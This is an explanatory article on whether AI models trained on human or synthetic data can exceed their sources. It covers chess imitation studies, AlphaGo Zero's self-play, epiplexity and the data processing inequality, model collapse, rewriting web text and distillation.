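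Zhang and colleagues think the effect disappeared at 1500 because the data was less varied. In common positions, games by players rated up to 1500 contained a narrower range of moves than games by weaker players. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player by more than random errors. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only three data sets, and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. A small network playing without a board might also be unable to get much beyond 1500, whatever games it learns from, since both successful networks stopped near that rating.

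The networks outperformed the players they learned from, but a rating of 1500 is still far below that of strong human players. The researchers warned that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not.

Variety also matters when models confer. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that deliberation improved the judgement of small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google more than pooling their answers did, but only when the models came from different families. The models weren't trained by imitation alone, so the study supports the point about shared errors but doesn't test whether a model trained only on human text can outdo the people who wrote it.

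### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the chess work to knowledge divided among many people. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partly wrong copies of it, and trained models on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. The experts' errors were spread over many different wrong answers, so the right answer could usually win with a fifth of the votes.

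People often share the same misconceptions, and a vote doesn't correct those. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. In the lawyer and doctor example, suppose the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the doctor writes the rest. Even at temperature 1, the model is right about law with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the doctor also writes 80% of the text about medicine, the model scores 82% overall, against 70% for each author. If they write equally about both subjects, the model scores 70%, and if each writes 80% of the text about the other's field, it scores 58%.

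For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues showed that a model can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is an expert's score on a question, g is the expert's share of the text on it, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, the expert who is better on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here, because it assumed that everyone answers equally often. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough such experts, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

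The condition doesn't hold for every subject. Cunningham noted that astrologers write the most about astrology, and that GPT-4 simply listed the characteristics of Virgos when asked about them in 2023.

A model that chooses the right author for each question can at most match the best person on that question. To go further, it has to answer questions that no single author could. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that join two facts. For example, a question might ask for the capital of the country where a person was born, when one expert knows the country of birth and another knows its capital.

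They trained a billion-parameter model on the single facts, plus 80,000 joined facts that an individual expert knew. On joined facts that no expert knew, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, although it had learned nearly all the single facts. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, its score rose above 60%. This meets Cunningham's hardest standard, but only for questions one easy step beyond what somebody already knew. Adding more joined facts to the training data steadily improved results, but the experts could supply only a limited number of them.

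### Predicting more than the writer knew

Prediction might also require abilities that no author had. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, pointed out that a text can be much easier to write than to predict. Someone can choose two prime numbers, multiply them, and write "3,233 = 53 × 61". A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor 3,233 to predict the primes. Nobody knows a practical way to do this when the primes are large enough. Similarly, a model has to predict the results in a scientific paper, which the scientists only had to report.

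The site If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a fuller example in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night, but he never found the laws that govern the planets. Johannes Kepler later used the records to work out that planets move in ellipses. Brahe only had to look at the sky to write each entry in his journal. A model that had read only texts written up to 1601 would have to predict each entry, which means working out when Mars will appear to turn and move backwards. Training would reinforce whatever helps the model do this, including an understanding of planetary motion that Brahe lacked.

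In the loss formula, error in predicting the position of Mars is part of the reducible loss, even if nobody alive in 1601 could have predicted it accurately. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model becomes as capable as the people it learns from. This is a good answer to the claim that imitation must stop at human level, and several critics of Yudkowsky's post accept at least this point.

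Training may still fail to produce the skill. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that there is no reason to expect existing designs to predict that well with a realistic model size and amount of data. Entries like Brahe's are also a tiny share of human writing, and under the quantization model, the skills that help predict the fewest tokens are learned last. A model might even predict Mars's position fairly well by extending the pattern of earlier positions, without finding any law. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges in a note that language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

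A model may also have a skill that its answers don't show. Cunningham imagines a model that has learned the true motion of Venus from astronomical records. If someone asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model predicts what a person would reply, including the person's mistakes. If the prompt instead begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model predicts the observation, and its answer may be better than any astronomer's. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays an error-prone character but is less error-prone herself.

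Mistakes can also build up over a long answer. One reader, explaining an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, noted that a model generating text reads its own output as if a person had written it. If it wrongly writes that a queen was captured, it continues as though that were true and makes more mistakes. Another reader replied that people make such slips too and correct them as they go. The examples came from ChatGPT in 2023, so they are weak evidence of how well current models recover from errors.

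### What imitation does limit

Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely moves even more likely, but never changes their ranking. Suppose 60% of players choose a natural-looking but bad move and 5% find the best one. A model that imitates them plays the best move 5% of the time at temperature 1 and almost never near temperature 0. A low temperature therefore removes rare good ideas along with rare blunders. If nobody in the data has played the best move, and nothing else in the data suggests that it is good, imitation won't teach the model to prefer it. AlphaZero didn't have this limit because it learned from its own games.

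Research on imitation in robots and simulated agents has run into the same limit. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that methods that assume the expert is flawless copy the expert's mistakes. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes an agent that outperformed its demonstrators because it was also rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations. The method works only on tasks where seeking novelty also tends to earn a good score, and part of the improvement comes from exploration rather than imitation.

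It is harder to say whether imitation can prepare a model to develop concepts that are missing from its data. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes imagines developers removing everything related to linear algebra from a model's training text, then giving the finished model several textbooks on the subject and asking it to build on them. He predicts that it would fail because its parameters stay fixed, so it has to interpret the textbooks again in a limited number of steps each time it produces a token. By contrast, months of studying the books would change a student's brain, so a page that once made no sense would become clear.

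A commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself and use them later, and that reinforcement learning might teach it to do this well. Byrnes answered that the model would find its own notes as unintelligible as the textbooks. Nobody has run the experiment that would test his prediction.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover what they call skill discovery. Cunningham (2026) describes a similar limit in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, writing that models trained on human judgement rarely exceed human expertise, while models trained against the real world can extend it. He offers this as a broad generalisation and doesn't measure how much each kind of training contributes. The leading models of 2026 have had both kinds, so their new results in mathematics and security can't show what imitation alone would have achieved.

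## Can data made by a computer teach anything new?

Data made by a computer can teach a program something new. Programs that trained only on games against themselves, for example, have become stronger than any human player. This seems to conflict with a standard theorem of information theory. If a developer uses a program to turn a fixed collection of human text into exercises, summaries or worked answers, the theorem implies that the new material can't contain more information about the world than the original text did. The theorem is correct, but its measure of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing time, which no real learner has.

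### The data processing inequality

The theorem, called the data processing inequality, concerns a chain of three things. W is the fact of interest, X is data that someone collected about it, and Y is whatever a program produces from X alone. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss, and a witness reports it correctly 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 of the 1 bit there is to know. If a second person hears the report and passes it on with a 10% error rate of their own, the new version is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. If they pass it on perfectly, it still carries 0.53. No rewording can raise the figure, because the second person never saw the coin.

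A language model that writes training text from what it has read is in the same position as the second person. Random sampling doesn't help, because the theorem already allows for chance. Computers also usually generate random numbers deterministically from a short seed.

Two related results look even stricter. Applying a fixed function to data cannot increase its Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a transformation can raise that by little more than the length of the transforming program. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program can implement a learning algorithm. By these measures, a system that starts from the rules and plays against itself gains at most a trivial amount of information.

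### Programs that learned from their own games

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn from records of games or by playing. AlphaGo Fan, the first version of DeepMind's Go program to be published, did both. One network learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict the winner by training on games that the first network played against itself.

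In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program used no human games. It began with the rules of Go and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win, and a search uses these outputs to look ahead.

For each move of a training game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation followed one line of play, at each step picking the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus. The bonus was larger for moves to which the network gave a higher probability, and it shrank each time the search tried the move. When a simulation reached a new position, the network estimated that position's value, and the search included the estimate in the averages of the moves that led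 there.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search tries A first, but a few moves later it keeps reaching positions that the network rates as bad. This lowers A's average rating, so the search shifts to B. If 1,120 of its 1,600 tries go to B and 240 go to A, the search gives B a probability of 70% and A 15%. These search probabilities, written π, usually favour much stronger moves than the network's original probabilities do.

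When the game is over, the rules determine the winner z, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. The second is the same kind of penalty as in next-token prediction, but the target is the search's recommendation instead of a human's choice. The third keeps the parameters small. The next time a similar position comes up, the network suggests B immediately, so the search can use its simulations to look further ahead. This produces better recommendations, which become the next training targets and can include good moves that no human player has tried.

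The final network shows how much of the search's work training had stored. Without looking ahead at all, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan with its search. With search it reached 5,185. (A lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning.)

Silver, Hubert and colleagues then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). They trained a separate network for each game, again starting from random play. VentureBeat (2018) reported that the journal *Science* accepted the work a year later, after peer review.

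| Program | Human games used in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes, then self-play | Beat European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes, then self-play | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, with self-play | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | None | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
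| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days, larger network | None | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | None | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | None | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | None | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

The 100–0 result exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When DeepMind's researchers trained several designs on the same games, two changes each added about 600 Elo points. A fairer test compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design that learned from human moves. The human-trained network started out stronger and remained better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

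AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours it captured stones greedily, like a beginner. It later found several standard corner sequences that professionals play, and eventually preferred variations that nobody had known. But it was late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn.

AlphaZero needed a lot of computing power to generate its training games. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but with 5,000 specialised chips generating games, that came to about 20,000 chip-hours. This training let it play with far less search. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second in the match, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

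### Structure and apparent randomness

The best move in any Go position follows from the rules. An observer with unlimited computing time could find it by checking every possible continuation, and would learn nothing from watching AlphaGo Zero play. Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity both measure information as it would appear to this observer. A program that can't examine every game can learn from the results of a long calculation, even if it already has the rules they were calculated from.

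Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information for a learner with a limited amount of computation. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X, and generate similar data, within a time limit T. From these they pick the one with the smallest total

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits. The second part is the expected number of bits still needed to specify the data once we have the program. For the winning program, the first part is the epiplexity S_T, which measures structure, and the second is the time-bounded entropy H_T, which measures what looks random to this learner.

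Here is an invented example with a million bits of data and three candidate programs.

| Program | Length in bits | Bits still needed | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics | 100 | 900,000 | 900,100 | A second |
| Many learned patterns | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 | An hour |
| Exact simulation | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | A billion years |

A learner with one second can only use the first program, so the epiplexity is 100 bits. With an hour, the second program is the best choice and the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. With unlimited time, the exact simulation is best and the epiplexity falls to 2,000 bits. The data are the same in all three cases. For chess, the exact simulation corresponds to a short program that searches every line of play to the end, while AlphaZero's network, with tens of millions of parameters, is more like the list of learned patterns.

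The simplest proof that computation can create information under this definition involves noise. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, the Shannon entropy is still at most 256 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for learners restricted to fast programs, nearly the whole output counts as random and almost none of it as structure. (The proof assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.)

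Learners need structure, however, and the theory of structure is much weaker. A second theorem shows that there are data whose epiplexity grows with their length, but it guarantees only that this growth is at least logarithmic. That is far less than trained networks appear to absorb, so the claim that computation can create a lot of learnable structure depends on experiments.

### Three rules with nearly the same program

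An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, and Finzi and colleagues compared three of them:

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.
- Under rule 30, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise copies the left neighbour.
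- Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1.

They ran each rule for 48 steps on a grid of 64 cells. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the last row from the first, and measured the information in 100 million tokens of last rows. The first row determines the last, so by Shannon's measure the last row adds no information under any of the rules. The three programs that generate the rows are also almost identical in length and running time.

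The models learned rule 15 almost immediately. After 48 steps, the rule has only moved the starting row 48 places along, so both the epiplexity and the apparent randomness were low. The models made no progress on rule 30, and its whole output counted as apparent randomness. On rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the researchers used more computation, and the epiplexity was high.

A developer therefore can't judge synthetic data by how much computation went into it. Finzi and colleagues advise against transformations that a short, fast program can undo, such as rule 15. But rule 30 is hard to undo, and the models still learned nothing from it, so this advice excludes some useless data without identifying useful data.

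### Learning more than the generating program contains

Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and interact when they collide. The rule doesn't specify these patterns, but a learner without enough computing power to simulate every step can use them to predict the outcome. The paper uses "emergence" to mean that a simple process creates regularities worth learning only because exact simulation takes too much computation.

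To test this, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared a model that predicted the last row directly with one that wrote out every fourth row on the way. At small computing budgets the direct model was better, and its epiplexity rose with the budget, presumably because it was learning more patterns and collisions. Above a certain budget the step-by-step model suddenly became better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think it had learned the short rule and was applying it over and over. They don't expect such a drop with natural data at realistic budgets, because exactly simulating whatever produced the data would take far too much computation.

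Another experiment tested whether a model can learn a method that the program generating its data never uses. The program writes 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, choosing each according to a table of probabilities that depend on the previous symbol. The model sees the table with some of its entries missing. The program only looks up probabilities, but to predict well, the model must also estimate the missing ones from the symbols it has seen so far. The models learned to do both, and the measured epiplexity was higher than when they saw the full table or none of it.

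This supports the argument in the previous section that predicting a text can require more than writing it did. It also means that a model trained on data from a simple program isn't limited to equally simple skills. But both tasks are small and artificial, and neither shows that models learn comparable skills from ordinary text.

### Whether the structure transfers

Even changing the order of existing data can affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues wrote chess games from Lichess in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final board. Both orders contain the same Shannon information. When the moves come first, the model can work out the board by following them. When the board comes first, the model has to infer moves that could have led to it, which is harder. With enough computation, models trained on the board-first version had higher loss and higher epiplexity. With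 little computation, there was no difference, probably because the models had learned only surface statistics common to both versions.

The researchers then gave a 10-million-parameter model of each kind 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the one trained with the board first was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. That model had the worse training loss, so a developer who compared the two orders by loss would have chosen the wrong one.

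Epiplexity may also help explain why training on text transfers to many other tasks. Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images using the same amount of computing for each. Text had the most structure and images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images counted as random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

For larger amounts of data, they derived a formula from the scaling curves. With plenty of computation, the epiplexity of 𝒟 tokens approaches

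S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × 𝒟^(1−β)

where β is the exponent on the amount of training data and D₀ is a constant for that kind of data. With the Chinchilla values for text, 0.285 and 1.49 billion, a trillion tokens contain about 11 gigabytes of structure and 330 gigabytes of apparent randomness. Ten times as much text would contain about five times as much structure. The same formula gives 18 times less structure for a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images. These figures extrapolate fitted curves and use a rough estimate of epiplexity, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes.

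Two earlier results are consistent with this. In one, training on automata of rule 54's class helped models on later tasks more than training on simpler or more chaotic rules. In the other, a program kept shifting a model's training towards the kinds of text on which the model's loss was falling fastest. This improved the model's results on seven tasks and two other text collections, and Finzi and colleagues found that it also raised the epiplexity. These are correlations across a few cases, and the researchers caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. For example, a model could learn a lot about an invented board game without getting better at medicine.

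### Measuring epiplexity

Nobody can search through every possible program, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 2 over a billion tokens, the area is a billion bits. The loss never falls on pure noise and falls at once on very simple data, so the area is small in both cases.

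This estimate is heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which does not bound the difference, and because it doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up how far apart their predictions are at each step, but it is typically 2 to 10 times slower. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, though the two methods mostly rank data sets in similar order. Both depend on the network design and training settings, so a large gap between two data sets is better evidence of a real difference than a small one.

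### Facts that computation cannot supply

Computation can only work out what the starting information already implies. AlphaZero could improve so much through self-play because the rules of chess fully define the game, and checking who won takes almost no computation. But no amount of play will teach it who won last year's world championship. Likewise, if a developer trains a robot in a simulator with the wrong friction, more simulation only produces more data with the same error.

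Finzi and colleagues suggest that synthetic data could in principle replace all natural data if computers could simulate the processes behind it precisely enough. But someone would still have to observe the laws and starting conditions to put into the simulation. If a text and the known laws of physics don't determine the melting point of a new alloy, rewriting the text won't reveal it, because processing data can't add information about what the data describes (the data processing inequality).

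The inequality no longer limits what a model can learn once new observations enter the chain. If a laboratory melts the alloy and returns the result, the training data no longer depend on the original text alone. A language model that retrains on its own unfiltered writing gets no new observations, and it lacks the search and final score that corrected AlphaGo Zero's mistakes. Its errors can build up from one round of training to the next, a problem known as model collapse.

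## What happens when language models train on text written by language models?

The outcome depends mainly on how developers produce the text and what they mix it with. If each model trains only on the unfiltered writing of the one before, the writing becomes less varied and less accurate. But a model trained on a mixture of web pages and rewritten web pages can learn as much as it would from web pages alone, using a fraction of the data. Most of the benefit seems to come from making existing material easier to learn, and there is little evidence so far that models gain skills the source material lacked.

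### How much human text is left

Developers turned to model-written text partly because the supply of human text is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and updated their figures in 2024. They multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average amount of text on a page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This gave 510 trillion tokens for the searchable web, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

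Epoch AI, the institute behind the study, then adjusted this number for quality and repetition. Earlier filtering experiments suggested that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on. But a model can train on the same text several times, which Epoch AI estimated is equivalent to having three to five times as much fresh text. It puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

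The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens would reach 400 trillion, the projected stock of text for 2028, in a little under four years. The full projection also gives 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock, with a range of 2026 to 2032. That date would come about a year earlier if developers trained smaller networks on more text than is optimal for training, so that the finished model takes less compute to run.

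Private text would not help for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using all of this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy. Paying ten million people to type eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year but cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models were reportedly already writing about half as many words, 36.5 trillion a year, in early 2024.

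Some people in the industry think the shortage has already arrived. According to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, Elon Musk said that developers had used up "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and would have to supplement it with synthetic data, though he gave no token count. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disagrees, and points out that almost all recent models learned from the public web. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still cites the projection by Villalobos and colleagues in warning that high-quality public text could run out within a few years, and adds that computing power is growing faster than the supply of data.

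### How rare material disappears

Suppose a collection of 1,000 sentences covers 100 unusual topics, with one sentence on each, and the other 900 sentences are about common topics. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences by drawing topics at random. The next model learns only from the new sentences, and so on. The chance that a given unusual topic is missing from the first new collection is

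(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.37

Once a topic is missing, its frequency is zero, so no later model can bring it back. On average, the losses go as follows.

| Generation | Unusual topics remaining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 16 |

After ten generations, the unusual topics together still fill a tenth of the collection on average, because each surviving topic now has about six sentences. The average frequencies therefore don't show the loss of variety. If the process continues long enough, all 1,000 sentences end up being about a single topic.

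*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) calls the loss of rare events early model collapse. In late collapse, the model's output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. The paper also proves that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples narrows toward zero width. Real networks add further errors because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible fit. As a result, they can produce text that the original model would never have written.

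They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then read the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and wrote a 64-token continuation of each, producing a dataset as large as the original for training the next generation. The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Without any original text in the later training rounds, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance declined only slightly.

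By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers by describing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers had generated the synthetic training text by searching for highly probable continuations, which leaves out unusual wording and probably made the decline faster.

### Keeping the original data

Developers have little reason to discard their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping it. They trained successive language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The loss on real test stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers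 kept all the stories.

The larger training set was only part of the explanation. In a control experiment that replaced the old stories with an equally large set of purely synthetic ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved that accumulation limits the error in linear models. A simple average shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of measurements and then generates a new batch around its estimate. The random error in each batch has variance v. If every new batch replaces the last, the errors add up to nv after n generations. If the developer keeps all the batches, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data. It shifts the estimate by 1/n of its own error and adds only v/n² to the variance. The total is

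v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < (π²/6) × v ≈ 1.64v

After 100 generations, the variance is 100v if new data replaces the old and 1.63v if data accumulates. In the control case, where each generation discards the old data but produces a larger batch, the variance is about 5.2v and keeps growing slowly.

In this example, accumulation prevents runaway error but never improves on the first estimate, which had a variance of v. The language models' loss sometimes fell, but this might be because later generations trained for more steps. Accumulation protected image models less. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained networks to generate faces, the error still rose slowly with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the original data in the language model experiment, so that experiment shows the value of keeping a good original collection, whether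 or not people wrote it.

In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) think limited computing power makes developers more likely to train on a sample of their old and new data than on all of it. They report that other researchers have since claimed the same π²/6 limit for all models.

Repeated training can also preserve structure. The theory in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on data whose parts combine in regular ways. The networks in that theory are much simpler than language models, so the result is suggestive at best.

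### What a filter adds

A filter can make synthetic data more accurate than the model that wrote it. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, a the chance that the filter accepts a right answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Among the accepted answers, the share of right ones is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a model is right 60% of the time and a filter accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then 93% of the accepted answers are right. If the filter accepts both kinds equally often, the share stays at 60%. The improvement depends on the filter accepting right answers more often than wrong ones, which it might do by running a program, checking a proof or comparing the text with real data. Rare material can still disappear, because the filter selects only from what the model wrote.

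*Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) introduces FROST, a filter that estimates how useful each synthetic example is from the changes that real examples would make to the model's parameters. In a commercial system for ranking advertisements, training on all the synthetic data gave worse results than training on real data alone, but training on the filtered synthetic data gave better results. This is good evidence that selection matters within one round of training, but the experiments didn't test whether FROST prevents collapse over many generations.

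Some methods don't check the model's output against any outside standard. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a model writes its own problems and solves each one several times. The method keeps problems whose answers agree well enough to be usable, but drops those the model already solves reliably. Agreement is a weaker check than comparison with real data because it fails when the attempts share a mistake.

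### Rewriting web pages

"Training on synthetic text" can refer to several practices. A developer might have a model rewrite a web article about vaccines in clearer prose, or write a textbook chapter from a few of the article's keywords. A developer might also train a small model on a stronger model's answers to medical questions, or train a model on text it generated without instructions about what to write.

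When a model rewrites a page, the facts come from the original. The model contributes clearer language and a more useful format, and may remove some clutter. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. In most of the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral rewrote pages from Common Crawl, either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters on topics drawn from the same pages. The researchers then measured the trained models' loss on 14 kinds of English text and a collection of Wikipedia articles.

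The table compares the results for billion-parameter models with training on web text alone.

| Synthetic share | Rewritten pages | Textbook chapters |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | Better; same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large data budgets | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| 67% | Better, and similar to 33% | Worse |
| 100% | No significant improvement | Notably worse |

A finer search found that the best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30% at every scale tested. The best share of question-and-answer text fell from about 50% to 30% as models and data sets grew.

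The five- to tenfold speed-up corresponds to a smaller change in loss than it might suggest, because returns on text diminish. On the Chinchilla curve, ten times as much text roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data. The comparison also used unfiltered web pages, so some of the benefit may come from cleaning up bad pages, in which case a developer who already filters carefully would gain less.

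Mixtures probably work better because each source has gaps. Kang and colleagues found that the models had high loss on words and symbols that were common in the tests but rare in their training text, and no single source covered them all. But these gaps don't fully explain the best mixture, because Common Crawl's word frequencies were closest to the test text's, and adding rewritten pages still helped.

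A stronger rewriter wasn't necessarily better. In another experiment, Llama models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters rewrote the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model's text was more useful than the smallest model's. The largest model's questions and answers were about as useful as the 8-billion-parameter model's, and its Wikipedia-style text was worse. This makes sense if the page supplies most of the content and the rewriter only has to present it well, though the researchers also suggested differences in variety and style as possible explanations.

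These results contradict the strongest warnings about collapse. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which even 1% synthetic data harmed a small model trained on children's stories, but they found no such harm from rewritten pages. Their fitted curves predicted the lowest eventual loss for a mixture of one-third Wikipedia-style text and two-thirds web pages. However, they trained on synthetic text for only one generation, and synthetic data looked less helpful for larger models than for larger data sets. Their predictions for models with up to 400 billion parameters are extrapolated from tests on models with at most 3 billion.

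### Writing textbooks

A textbook chapter that a model writes from a few keywords depends much more on what the model has already learned. It adds value mainly by selecting that knowledge, explaining it in order and supplying worked examples and exercises. Mistakes are also more likely, because the model has no source page to follow.

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, small models did best with less than 5% synthetic textbook-style material, and the best share rose with scale. They thought the high loss from larger shares resembled early predictions of model collapse. However, they measured how well the models predicted ordinary text and didn't test reasoning. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model partly on similar material, and the "Phi-4 Technical Report" argues that such material particularly helps reasoning when more web text would add little. The report also acknowledges weaker factual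 knowledge and a greater risk of invented facts. Both findings could be right, since exercises can teach a model to reason without helping it predict ordinary text.

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a method between rewriting existing text and writing freely. Its system, SynthLLM, creates new data sets for mathematical reasoning from documents in an ordinary training corpus, which supply a wide range of topics.

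### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student benefits from the teacher's own data and training. If the teacher was trained on private laboratory records, its answers can pass some of that chemistry knowledge to a student that wasn't trained on them. The student may also be trained on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. For "She put the kettle on the", these show that "stove" and "hob" are both sensible, while a written sentence shows only one ending.

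The teacher can be a group of models. The 2026 paper on training-time augmentation describes earlier work in which researchers trained several models on a limited amount of text, with strong measures against overfitting. Together the models made better use of the text than a single model trained on it repeatedly, and the researchers could distil much of this improvement into a far smaller student. The student therefore benefited from the extra computation without any additional human text.

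Vu and colleagues studied a less deliberate form of distillation, in which companies train on web pages that other companies' models wrote. They cite an estimate that AI-generated material makes up as much as 40% of content on some popular sites, such as Quora. In their mathematical model, each company starts with public and private data, then trains repeatedly on a mixture of that data and every company's output. If a company's own data isn't enough to answer a question, it may still learn the answer from the others. In their experiments, language models could also learn unfamiliar concepts this way, but they became more alike on tasks they shared.

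This kind of learning doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because the teachers' private data contain observations that the student lacked. But it doesn't explain how the best teacher got its skills, since the leading model has no better model to copy.

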